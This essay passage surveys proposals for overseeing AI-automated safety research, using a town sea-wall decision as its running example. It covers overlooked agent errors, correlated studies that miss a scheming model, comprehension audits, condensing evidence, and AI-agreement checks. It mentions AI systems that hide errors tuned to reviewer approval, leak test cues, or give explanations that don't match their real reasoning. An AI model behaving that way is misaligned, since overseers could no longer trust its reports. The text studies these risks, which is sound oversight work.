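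Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to spot. Training on human approval discourages the errors that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Future safety arguments may rely on concepts that no human can follow. Agents can also produce research so quickly that reviewers have to hurry. Once agents design the safety metrics, a flaw in one metric affects every later study that tries to improve a model's score on it.

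The point about approval has experimental support, but the others are predictions. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained this way. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch, and they don't measure how often reviewers miss errors made by agents or by human researchers.

### How sound studies can support a false conclusion

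Even if every study is sound, people can draw the wrong conclusion by treating the studies as independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of what drives an AI's behaviour. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each study has a 0.9 chance of passing a safe system and a 0.3 chance of passing an unsafe one, and all ten pass the system. If the studies are independent, the results favour safety by

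(0.9 / 0.3)¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1

Now suppose the studies share an assumption that has a 0.2 chance of being false. If it is false, they can't detect danger, and each passes the system with probability 0.9 whether or not it is safe. The chance that all ten pass a safe system is still 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. For an unsafe system, the chance is

0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.07

The results now favour safety by only about 5 to 1. Someone who started out thinking safety and danger were equally likely should put the chance of danger at one in six, not one in 59,050.

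| Studies passed | Odds for safety if the studies are independent | Odds for safety if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |

A thousand more studies of the same kind would not raise the odds above 5 to 1, because they could not rule out the 0.2 chance that the assumption is false. Investigating the assumption would help more. If researchers reduced the chance that it is false to 0.02, the original ten studies would favour safety by about 50 to 1. Varying the assumptions would also help. Two groups of five studies, each group relying on a separate assumption with a 0.2 chance of being false, would give odds of about 24 to 1.

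A reviewer who checked the ten studies one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. Debate is less useful here than when one premise is false, because the mistake is in how people combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods of dividing up supervision don't handle combining results satisfactorily.

Studies can share weaknesses because they were written by the same model, reviewed by people with the same biases, or based on the same methods. Checking the studies in pairs may not reveal the connection. For example, if someone tosses two coins and records whether they match, any two of these three results are independent, but together they determine the third. Many papers can also become unreliable at once if a new model gains an ability that they assumed models lacked.

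The same problem could arise with the sea wall. Separate reports on its foundations, the town's borrowing and the evacuation routes might all use one forecast of the sea level. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a tool from safety engineering called a Bayesian belief network, which is a diagram of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. The official could use a simple version that lists the forecast behind each report, but it would show her only the connections somebody had noticed.

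### Auditing people's understanding

Reviewers who hurry through AI-written work may approve things they don't understand. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that AI companies let independent experts test for this. An audit would work roughly as follows:

1. The auditors choose a piece of research, either at random or because it seems risky, and study it before they notify the team responsible.
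2. They call the team to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
3. The team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find documents, but not to answer questions.
4. The auditors grade the team's understanding. If the team fails, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until the team has remedied the gaps.

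Every important aspect of the work needs at least one person who understands it. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers in the field don't know. A department that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything, but individuals would not face discipline.

Random audits can detect a widespread loss of understanding with fairly little work. If teams would fail an audit on a quarter of a company's projects, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, it takes 90 audits for the same chance. No company has tried a pilot yet, but Bodkin and colleagues estimate that one with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting setup.

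Some evidence suggests that reviewers are under strain. In open-source AI projects, the amount of code regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of the earlier rate for code with signs of AI use and 46% for other code. Reviewers may have paid less attention, but the drop in comments doesn't prove that they understood less.

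Passing an audit would also not prove that the work is right. Under Bodkin and colleagues' grading rules, errors of scientific judgement do not count as failures of comprehension. A nineteenth-century physicist could have passed an audit on the aether. Audits could expose careless approval, but a team could explain all ten studies perfectly and still accept the false assumption behind them. Auditors might be better able to catch such an assumption if they asked every team what its work had in common with the rest of the evidence.

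A council could adapt the idea by having an outside engineer question the official before it votes on the staged wall. The official would have to explain, without asking an AI, why the town should build low first and what would happen if houses appeared on the strip of land behind the wall. If she couldn't, the council would know not to rely on her approval, but it would still need somebody who understood the plan.

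### Condensing the evidence

Researchers could have an AI condense hundreds of studies so that people don't have to understand them all. The AI could select the most important ones, but people would then have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more ambitious version, which they call compactification. One agent would write a few new papers that capture the lessons of the whole collection. A second agent would read only these papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and the first agent would be scored on how accurate those predictions were. People would then have fewer papers to check and fewer connections between them to work out.

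Bowkis and colleagues offer this as an idea for future research and report no test of it. One risk is that the score rewards agreement with the original studies, including their mistakes. If both agents take the shared assumption for granted, the second can predict the conclusions without being told it, so the first gains nothing by mentioning it. A three-page version of the 300 pages on the sea wall could omit that the town must be able to raise the wall later and still let another AI predict the recommendation perfectly. The official would save days of reading but lose her best chance of noticing the omission. A person or a different AI could reduce the risk by searching the original studies for assumptions that the condensed papers leave out.

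### Training on easier tasks

When an AI's work is hard to judge, developers could instead train it on related tasks that people can grade, and trust its skill to carry over. For example, if they want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, they could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since they can check those predictions.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in a February 2026 interview that training AI on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will improve it on other tasks. Bowkis and colleagues don't count models' good writing as evidence that skill will carry over to tasks that people judge badly, because people can recognise and reward good writing. An AI might also become excellent at predicting the results of honesty tests that don't measure honesty.

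This approach requires little of the official because she doesn't have to follow the reasoning. But she has to assume, without testing it, that success on the tasks developers can grade will carry over to the one she cares about, as she would if she relied on a good track record on smaller projects.

Researchers could test that step on work that experts can judge but other people can't. They would train an AI using only non-experts' judgements of easier tasks, then ask experts to grade it on the harder ones. They could also use completed research that was too recent to be in the AI's training data. Success would be encouraging, but experts might be no better than beginners at judging a forty-year plan.

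### Refusing strategies that nobody can explain

The official could reject any strategy whose reasons nobody understands. Andrulis and colleagues argue for basing trust on explanation, which supports this approach. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless". They want companies to follow a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They would relax this only given a strong case that full automation was safe.

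In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) argue that such a rule is too dangerous for military commanders. In 1863, during the American Civil War, General Grant planned to march on Vicksburg without a protected supply line. General Sherman expected a disaster but followed orders, and the city fell. Hill and Blair expect AI to propose strategies that seem just as reckless, and warn that a commander who rejects them may lose to an enemy who accepts them. They add that demanding an explanation might not help, because the AI could give one that doesn't reflect its actual reasoning.

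One proposal is to rely on agreement between AIs that different teams have developed independently. Artillery crews similarly fire only when separate calculations match. If the AIs disagree, people investigate before anyone acts. Comparing answers may catch errors peculiar to one system, but two crews who start from the same wrong coordinates will agree on the wrong target. Independently developed AIs may also have learned from much of the same material. If there is a one in five chance that they share a blind spot like the one in the ten studies, agreement among ten of them is hardly better evidence than agreement among five.

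Vicksburg is also a weak precedent for a sea wall. Hill and Blair picked a reckless-looking plan that worked, and Sherman already knew and trusted the man who proposed it. In a war, people also learn fairly soon whether a plan has succeeded.

How much the official loses by refusing depends on what else she could do. Suppose the best plan she understands is worth 70 points. The AI recommends a plan she doesn't understand, which is worth 80 if its reasoning is right and 20 if it is wrong. If p is the chance that the reasoning is right, the AI's plan is worth 20 + 60p on average, which exceeds 70 only when p is above five-sixths. She has little basis for such confidence in reasoning she can't follow, so she should refuse. But if the plan she understands is worth only 30 points, the AI's plan is better on average whenever p is above one-sixth. Refusal makes more sense for a town with a decent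 ordinary plan than for a commander who is about to lose.

The town also has time that the commander lacks. Go players began to understand AlphaGo's ideas within months, and the official could spend that long asking for examples, consulting engineers and looking for assumptions that the AI's reports share. If the baffling plan and the ordinary one both begin with buying the strip of land, she can approve only that purchase in the meantime.
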